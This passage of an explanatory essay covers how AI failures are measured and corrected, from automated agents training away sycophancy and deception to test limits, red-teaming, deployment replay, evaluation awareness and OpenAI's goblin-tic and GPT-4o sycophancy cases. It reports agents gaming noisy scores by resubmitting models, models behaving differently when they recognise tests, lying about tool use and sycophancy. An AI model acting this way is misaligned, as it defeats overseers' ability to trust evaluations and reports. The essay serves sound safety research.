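| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | A different privacy regulation |
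| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success and ignores what the user wants | Choices in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round an agent read a survey of published research and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. The agents knew the names of their target benchmarks but not the test items. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method. A separate program did the scoring.

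### How the scoring worked

For each benchmark, the scoring program computed how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A closed fraction of 1 means the benchmark no longer detects the fault, and a negative value means training made the fault worse. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions.

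Suppose a failure has three benchmarks, with baselines of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20, and a method raises the scores to 0.90, 0.76 and 0.36. The fractions of the gap to a perfect score that it closes are 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, 0.16/0.40 = 0.4 and 0.16/0.80 = 0.2. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 0.064, which is 0.4. A second method reaches 0.95 and 0.90 on the first two benchmarks but leaves the third at 0.20, so its fractions are 0.9, 0.75 and 0. The ordinary average would put the second method ahead, at 0.55 against 0.47, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't score well by fixing the easy part of a failure and ignoring the rest.

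The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability, which covered college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. A drop counted as clear if the trained model's whole margin of error lay below the untrained model's. With only 200 or 300 items per test, a score could fall by about 11 points before the method was rejected. The score for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues accept that their check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

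### What the agents achieved

The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's own summary. On the held-out tests, the best method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Chen and colleagues then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios meant to bring out the failure. The model talks to the target for one, three or five turns and grades the worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10. The corrected models did better than the originals on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. These audits are probably the best evidence in the report, because they share no scenarios with the benchmarks and weren't used to choose the methods.

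The improvement under audit varied a lot. For prompt injection the grade fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, where the agents had closed 82 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. A deception method from the middle of the leaderboard did as well under audit as the winner, so the later gains on the benchmarks may not have carried over at all. Chen and colleagues looked at this for only two failures and do not settle on an explanation.

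They also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the version that Anthropic released closed 72 per cent. But the agents in this experiment were optimising the Petri score directly, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

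### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to describe a training method, which the team implemented and scored the same way. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

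However, the people never saw a score, so they couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents revised theirs dozens of times. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with some random error, the top score would on average be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope that random error would raise its score.

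Anthropic reports in its summary that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, compared with 20 per cent for the human proposals. But these figures compare the best method from each run with the average human proposal. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine, and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

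Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. This suggests that the agents' advantage came less from the quality of their first ideas than from the chance to measure them and try again, as supporters of behavioural control would expect.

### What the search needed from people

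Before the agents started, people had named each failure, written tests for it and checked that the tests worked. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 items and 25 model answers by hand before accepting a benchmark. They point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study, so agents have no score to improve.

The choice of benchmarks also mattered a great deal. In one experiment, the agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark to optimise for. Their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on one and closed 2.0 per cent on the other, so the model had learned very little about prompt injection beyond the first benchmark. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, with 24 agents in three teams, each team made good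 progress on its own benchmark, but its winning method barely changed the average score on three others.

Someone therefore has to judge which tests are signs of the same failure but differ enough that a model can't pass them all by a trick. This requires understanding the behaviour, but not the computations behind it. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well results from a given benchmark will generalise, and recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

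People also have to anticipate how a score could rise for the wrong reason. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. The version with the highest safety score, 48.0, had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this and added a check for it, so they rejected that version. The best version that passed scored 21.6. Without the check, the search would have selected a less helpful model and recorded it as a safer one.

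### How much theory the search used

The agents drew on earlier research rather than trying changes at random. They read a survey of existing methods and of why each failure arises, and 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In one comparison, agents without internet access closed 29.4 per cent of the sycophancy gap when they had the survey and 20.7 per cent when they didn't. Chen and colleagues consider this difference only suggestive, because repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more.

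Each agent also had to explain in its short paper why its method should work, and the published example makes many claims about mechanisms. The winning method for deception assumes that a model under pressure still has the right belief and that the pressure changes only what it reports. The method trains the model on pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so the model has to respond to the statement's truth rather than to the pressure. To protect the model's knowledge, it also leaves unchanged the parts of the network that earlier research had linked to stored facts. The best human proposal for deception rests on almost the same diagnosis and cites an experiment on the same model, in which copying activations from a neutral prompt into a pressured one raised resistance to pressure from 49 to 86 per cent.

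However, Chen and colleagues measured only whether the methods worked, not whether the arguments for them were right. A method can work for reasons its author never thought of. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that behaviour can be corrected without any theory, but better evidence that nobody has to verify the theory first, as long as changes are kept or rejected based on measurements.

### Whether knowing where a fact is stored helps to change it

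If unverified theories are useful, accurate knowledge of a model's internals might be even more useful. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential test of this idea. It studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and causal tracing, a technique that estimates where a model stores a fact.

To trace the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a researcher gives the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records its activations. The model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher then runs the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, the researcher copies the original activations from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

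Hase and colleagues found that the strength of a tracing result in a layer barely predicted whether editing the fact there would succeed. They tested 652 facts with ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by changing the parameters of one layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, where ROME users normally edit this model, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to change. ROME worked more than 96 per cent of the time on average at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

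Hase and colleagues then redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Success now depended somewhat on the tracing results, but ignoring them and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better. They concluded that better mechanistic understanding may not always show how best to change a model's behaviour. Even so, research into how models store facts had given ROME's inventors a good idea for a method, although the measurements for individual facts didn't help anyone apply it.

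Looking inside the model did help with deleting facts. Hase reports in the talk slides *AI Safety Through Interpretable and Controllable Language Models* that attackers could recover up to 38 per cent of facts that researchers had supposedly deleted from a model. When the researchers also deleted the information from the model's intermediate layers, the figure fell to 2.4 per cent. A developer who checked only the model's ordinary answers could have believed the facts were already gone.

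### Prompting against steering

Developers can also change behaviour by altering activations while the model writes, which researchers call steering. Many hoped that steering would give finer control than prompts or fine-tuning, especially with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites each row of activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model usually labels the features. To make a model talk about the bridge, a researcher finds the feature labelled with its name and increases that feature's strength.

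*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with simpler methods on 500 concepts and two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. In the steering test, each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to ordinary requests. A judge model marked each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the request and writing fluently, and a zero on any of the three made the overall score zero. In the detection test, each method had to recognise whether a text contained the concept. A score of 0.5 on this test is chance level and 1 is perfect.

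| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (three variants) | 0.615 to 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Difference in means, among the simplest internal methods, takes the average activations for texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and adds the result to the model's activations. It was excellent at detecting concepts but poor at producing them. When Wu and colleagues replaced the labelled features with those that best detected each concept, detection improved sharply, but steering became slightly worse. Hase and colleagues had found a similar gap between locating a fact and changing it.

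Wu and colleagues admitted that poor labels were partly responsible for the low scores of sparse autoencoders, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports them. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them with the tags users had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They kept only the 50 best matches among the features that also seemed able to influence the output, and tuned the strength of each one separately. The selected features came close to LoRA, one of the fine-tuning methods in Wu and colleagues' comparison, but fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions, but for a developer who just wants the behaviour to change, that advantage is a good reason to use a prompt. Their result covers only features that passed a demanding selection,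 so it doesn't mean a developer can expect to find a good feature for any given concept.

The automated researchers provide some evidence from 2026 that internal methods can help. To find out which techniques mattered for sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with some of them forbidden. When agents could build their own data but could only fine-tune on example answers, they closed at most 4.5 per cent of the gap. Agents that could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself reached 18.7 per cent. Unrestricted agents reached 26.4 per cent, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to steering, which the agents used to push the model away from sycophancy while it produced answers for the final model to learn from. Each figure comes from a single run and covers only the benchmarks the agents were trying to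 improve on.

This kind of steering needs access to a model's activations, but not necessarily an explanation of what they do. Like difference in means, it can use a direction found by comparing two sets of examples, and the agents kept it when the score went up. It is therefore stronger evidence that being able to intervene inside a model is useful than that having a mechanistic explanation is.

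### Estimating what a prompter can reach

Prompting does so well in these comparisons that its limits are worth measuring. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate what prompting can achieve while treating the model as a black box. It borrows two ideas from control theory. An output is reachable from a given opening message if some series of prompts leads to it. A model is controllable over a range of outputs if a user can reach all of them from any opening message.

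Their method is to hold many conversations and record where they end up. Suppose the possible results fall into N groups, and a tester wants to find every group that comes up with a probability of at least p. The chance that m independent conversations all miss one such group is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, the tester needs

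m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and at least N conversations in any case. With ten groups and both p and δ at 0.05, 104 conversations are enough. The tester then repeats the procedure from a number of opening messages and keeps the results that were reachable from all of them. The calculation makes no assumptions about how the model works.

Cheng and colleagues asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories with a set level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the model received an automatic message with the level it had produced and whether that was too formal or too informal. They ran 204 conversations from each of 61 opening messages. Without examples, none of the models covered the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range, but SmolLM3-3B covered only 57 per cent of it. Even the successful models often overshot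 the target after feedback.

A model that can reach every level also doesn't necessarily produce the one a user asks for. Larger models did better, but in a test of Qwen models given no examples, even the one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random. Results also varied a good deal between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing strings of a given length, but the best of four image generators was typically off by about 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20.

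Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and that developers should measure it for each use instead of assuming it. The guarantee applies only to the prompts, opening messages and scoring method that the tester chose, and a better prompt might still work where those failed. Because the method doesn't examine the model's internals, it also can't explain why a failure occurred. It can show a developer which levels of formality SmolLM3-3B doesn't reach, but not whether to change the feedback, the training data or something else.

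## What testing can show about failures it did not find

Cheng and colleagues' formula starts from the chance that a run of independent conversations misses something the model can produce. A developer can use the same expression to work out what a clean test result is worth. If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the developer rules out any value of p that would make the clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

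(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than a few dozen tests this limit is very close to 3/n.

After ten thousand clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000 requests, or 300 failures a day on a service that handles a million requests daily. Lowering that limit to one in ten million takes about 30 million clean tests, and the service could still fail once every ten days. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

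### What the calculation assumes

The tests have to be independent, and often they aren't. If a developer makes 10,000 prompts by rewording 50 scenarios, and the model treats every version of a scenario alike, the run amounts to 50 tests and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6 per cent. The tests also aren't independent if the developer has trained the model against them.

The test requests also have to come from the same mix as real ones. If the test set leaves out a kind of request that makes up 1 per cent of real use, the model could fail on every such request, and no number of tests on the other 99 per cent would reveal it.

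Finally, a test finds a failure only if the grader recognises it. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If nobody has told the grader to look for a certain habit, the limit doesn't apply to that habit. Developers can plant faults in a model to estimate how many their methods miss. Anthropic has released 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours for this purpose, though they only show how well a method detects the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

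### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argued that testing can't establish the reliability that systems such as flight controls need. The usual requirement was a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that fails on one ten-hour mission in a billion runs for about ten billion hours between failures, so seeing a single failure would take, on average, over a million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

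They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as they fix it. In one experiment, successive repairs cut a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to under 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of the 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare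 enough, engineers would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

Butler and Finelli expected engineers to go on using voting, and to use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They concluded that engineers would have to choose between these methods for ultra-reliable systems by extrapolation or by reasoning that no experiment can check. Neither method is easy to apply to language models. There is no complete specification of good behaviour, and a second model that checks the first may miss the same failures, because developers train both on much the same text. But AI developers do supplement tests with other arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to commit sabotage, citing experience of earlier models and the incentives that training creates before it turns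 to test findings.

How far the argument applies depends on the reliability required. Littlewood agrees in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels engineers can justify scientifically are relatively modest. Ashmore (2014) replies in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A chatbot that may occasionally say something foolish needs only modest reliability, which a large company can afford to test for. An AI agent that could do irreversible damage with one action needs reliability closer to the standard for flight controls.

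### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether a model failed, but a model that refuses a harmful request nearly every time may still comply once in thousands of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measure the chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour, which they call the request's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by putting the same request to the model many times. The tester can also compute the probability of one exact wording of an answer from the probabilities the model assigns to successive tokens.

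In a large set of requests, a few are much more likely than the rest to elicit the behaviour being tested for. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one request in n. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold, which extreme value theory gives some reason to expect. They fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, then extended it to larger n.

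For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has a probability above 10^−8 of drawing out the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving each time requests become ten times rarer, one request in 10,000 will have a probability above 10^−2, and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 10^−1. The developer should then expect the worst of 100,000 requests to draw out the behaviour about one time in ten, although only one request in the test had a probability above one in 10,000.

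Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had another model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also tested whether any of 100,000 system prompts would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose actions such as seeking power. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not.

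They also show that a model can be risky even if each request carries little risk. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

These checks simulated deployment by drawing the test requests and the later requests from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. The method also needs near misses in the test sample. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. That model would probably produce no near misses in a sample that never mentioned that year.

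### Searching for the kinds of request that cause trouble

A developer can also search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. Many automated searches adjust the wording of a prompt until the model misbehaves, but real users are unlikely to type the strange prompts that result. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of request instead. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A category, such as requests in Chinese about family roles, is a short description that covers many possible messages.

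They used 1.4 million user messages from public collections to train one model to write category descriptions and another to write typical messages for a given category. They also wrote 12 principles that an assistant should follow, such as not being sexist, and trained a scoring model for each. To test a category against a principle, a program generates 16 messages, collects the target model's answers, and averages the scores for how badly the answers break the principle.

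One version of the search uses reinforcement learning to train the first model to propose categories with worse and worse scores. The other keeps the five worst exchanges found so far, has Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe what their messages have in common, and tries variations on that description. Each version sent 102,400 messages to the target model. In every comparison, both versions found categories that scored much worse than the worst category found by random sampling with the same number of messages.

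Rahn and colleagues also used a filter to exclude messages that openly asked for bad behaviour. Some of the remaining failures would have been hard to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes, such as staging accidents for insurance money, when users asked for a short list of ideas for grey-market car businesses, which are unofficial but legal. Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China when asked for an essay on the Spring Festival. Llama-3.1-8B was especially likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when the request was in Chinese and asked for a timeline. Rahn and colleagues suspect that models pick up such accidental associations because developers train them on separate batches of data, but their search did not rely on this theory.

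Nobody has checked how often these categories occur in real use, so the search produces a list of weaknesses, not a failure rate. A search that finds no failures doesn't put a limit on the failure rate either, because the 3/n calculation applies only to random samples. The search can show where a model breaks a principle, but somebody has to write the principle first.

### Replaying real conversations

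The most direct way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. After release, the same graders count the known kinds in real conversations, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecasts made from the earlier counts.

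Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, six of which show how widely the results varied:

| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
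| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and wrong about the direction of change. A developer who relied on it would have thought the problem was nearly fixed when it was about to triple.

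OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts with a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. That is a good result for rates this low, but many rates barely change between releases. Over all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better on the main statistical measure than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Where a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecasts had a smaller error than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. Over three releases, for kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed this much, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13. Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, then improved their method after the release and replaced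 the forecasts, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Most of the large errors arose because the replay software differed from the live service. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5 times without that difference. Accurate replay is harder when a model uses software tools, because its next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool use, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Without either, it did so 11.6 per cent of the time.

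Outside researchers generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

The audit for new misbehaviour comes closest to finding failures nobody has named. For GPT-5.4, it covered about 700,000 real replies and found nothing new. By the 3/n rule, that would limit any new misbehaviour to about 4 in a million replies. Williams and colleagues claim a looser limit of about 29 in a million, because they assume that the audit needs ten examples to detect a pattern and allow for up to ten new patterns at once. They also assume that the audit always detects a pattern once it has ten examples. The only support for this last assumption is that, in hindsight, the audit would have caught calculator hacking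 before GPT-5.1 came out, and calculator hacking was relatively common.

### When a model recognises a test

All of this assumes that a model treats a test like any other request. A model that can recognise tests may behave well only when it recognises one, and *Where we are on evaluation awareness* points out that models that look the same on a test may behave differently in use.

Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of a developer's tests and always behaves well on those. Of 10,000 tests without a failure, only 100 then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so under the 3/n rule the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03 per cent to 3 per cent. This is the worst case, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would in use.

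Current models seem able to recognise most tests. Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 full records of its sessions and asked whether each was a test or real use. The copies labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of sessions from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. The researchers also examined GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In tests for scheming, the model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 per cent of sessions, compared with 0.12 per cent in real use.

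Other measurements suggest that models are getting better at recognising tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos model was more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested. An earlier study, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, examined activations in 15 models and found a clearer distinction between tests and real use in the larger ones.

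There is also evidence that recognising a test changes what models do. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* discusses an experiment from an Anthropic system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Researchers altered a model's activations to suppress its recognition of tests, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that covert behaviour increased when his team removed reasoning about being tested from a model's chain of thought.

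The effect doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests when the system prompt announced that safety researchers would review its answer. The same announcement made Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the review in its reasoning, so a developer who only read the reasoning would have missed the effect. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also warns that monitoring what models write can miss such effects, and it studies their activations instead.

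Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognising tests, but they cover only situations that have already come up in ordinary use. To learn what an agent would do with an unusual opportunity for sabotage, a developer has to invent one, and models recognise invented scenarios most easily. Making the scenarios more realistic may help. Otherwise the developer has to look inside the model to find out whether it treated the scenario as a test, which can determine how much the behavioural evidence is worth.

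### What testers need to know in advance

The claim that testing can replace understanding is most convincing for failures that are fairly common, occur in familiar kinds of conversation, and are easy for a grader to recognise. Lying about tools is a good example. OpenAI correctly forecast that its rate would roughly triple in GPT-5.4, without any explanation of why. If such a failure gets past testing and does limited harm, the developer can find it in the first days of use and correct it.

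The claim is weaker for rare failures that do serious harm the first time they occur. OpenAI doesn't expect replayed conversations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial tests and targeted analysis for it. Jones and colleagues' forecasts extend to rarer behaviour, but a tester has to define that behaviour first. Rahn and colleagues' search requires a written principle, and most of OpenAI's figures come from graders for behaviours already listed. In each case, people supply an idea of what would count as a failure, and the method is used to find where it happens or how often.

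As the asthma rule showed, the idea of what to test doesn't have to come from a mechanistic explanation. Someone who knew that a model's training data linked insecure code to the year 2024 would know to put that year in a test prompt. When a developer gives a model a new tool, past conversations contain no examples of its use, so someone has to work out what could go wrong before writing a test.

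## Tracing a fault to its cause

OpenAI noticed that its models had begun to mention goblins months before it could explain why, and during those months the habit grew.

### From a verbal tic to a reward

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI searched the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before the release, and "gremlin" about 1.5 times as often. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

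The habit returned more strongly in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI now compared groups of users. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, Nerdy, had a system prompt with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as elsewhere. If the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

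The prompt accounted for some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out: it scored the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited. Because the answers compared were to the same task, the result can't merely reflect higher scores for tasks where goblins naturally come up, such as fantasy stories.

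This didn't explain why goblins were mentioned in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present, so it measured how often the words came up during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the setting where training rewarded it, and that later training could strengthen it. Developers sometimes fine-tune models on answers that earlier models wrote, so a high-reward answer that mentions a goblin can become training data for the next model. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

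### Suppressing the habit and removing its cause

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor.

Employees noticed the goblin habit when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction was never to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard coded anti goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions a user who still saw goblins after an update meant to curb them, though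 that is only one report. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wants the goblins back. Removing the instruction would bring them back only if the model still had the habit.

The instruction, like a user's ban on em dashes, left the cause in place, so it did nothing to stop the next model from learning the same habit. To prevent that, OpenAI had to find out which reward and data were responsible and change them. The investigation probably improved the instruction too. A developer who had counted only goblins would have had no reason to ban pigeons, but the instruction bans the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that OpenAI identified as tics.

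The habit came back partly because it hadn't been explained, but also because OpenAI thought the problem looked small and let it rest. OpenAI had measured the increase in November and could have penalised "goblin" and "gremlin" in training straight away, without knowing where they came from. That might have removed both words from GPT-5.5. But the reward favoured metaphors with creatures in general, so the model might well have kept using trolls and pigeons.

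OpenAI reached this training-level explanation by sorting conversations and comparing scores, without describing anything inside the model. A model helped with the comparison by examining answers, not by reporting why it used the word.

This is one case, investigated and written up by the developer responsible. OpenAI doesn't report running the strongest test, which would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, so some other change that encouraged playfulness could have raised both rates. OpenAI also doesn't say how strongly the reward favoured goblins or why it favoured them over, say, wizards. Other faults may be much harder to trace, since a program can find the word "goblin" in millions of answers but can't find bad judgment that way. Developers also have more reason to publish successful investigations than failed ones, so we can't infer from this case how often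 such searches find a cause.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more serious fault by removing it first and looking for the cause afterwards. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

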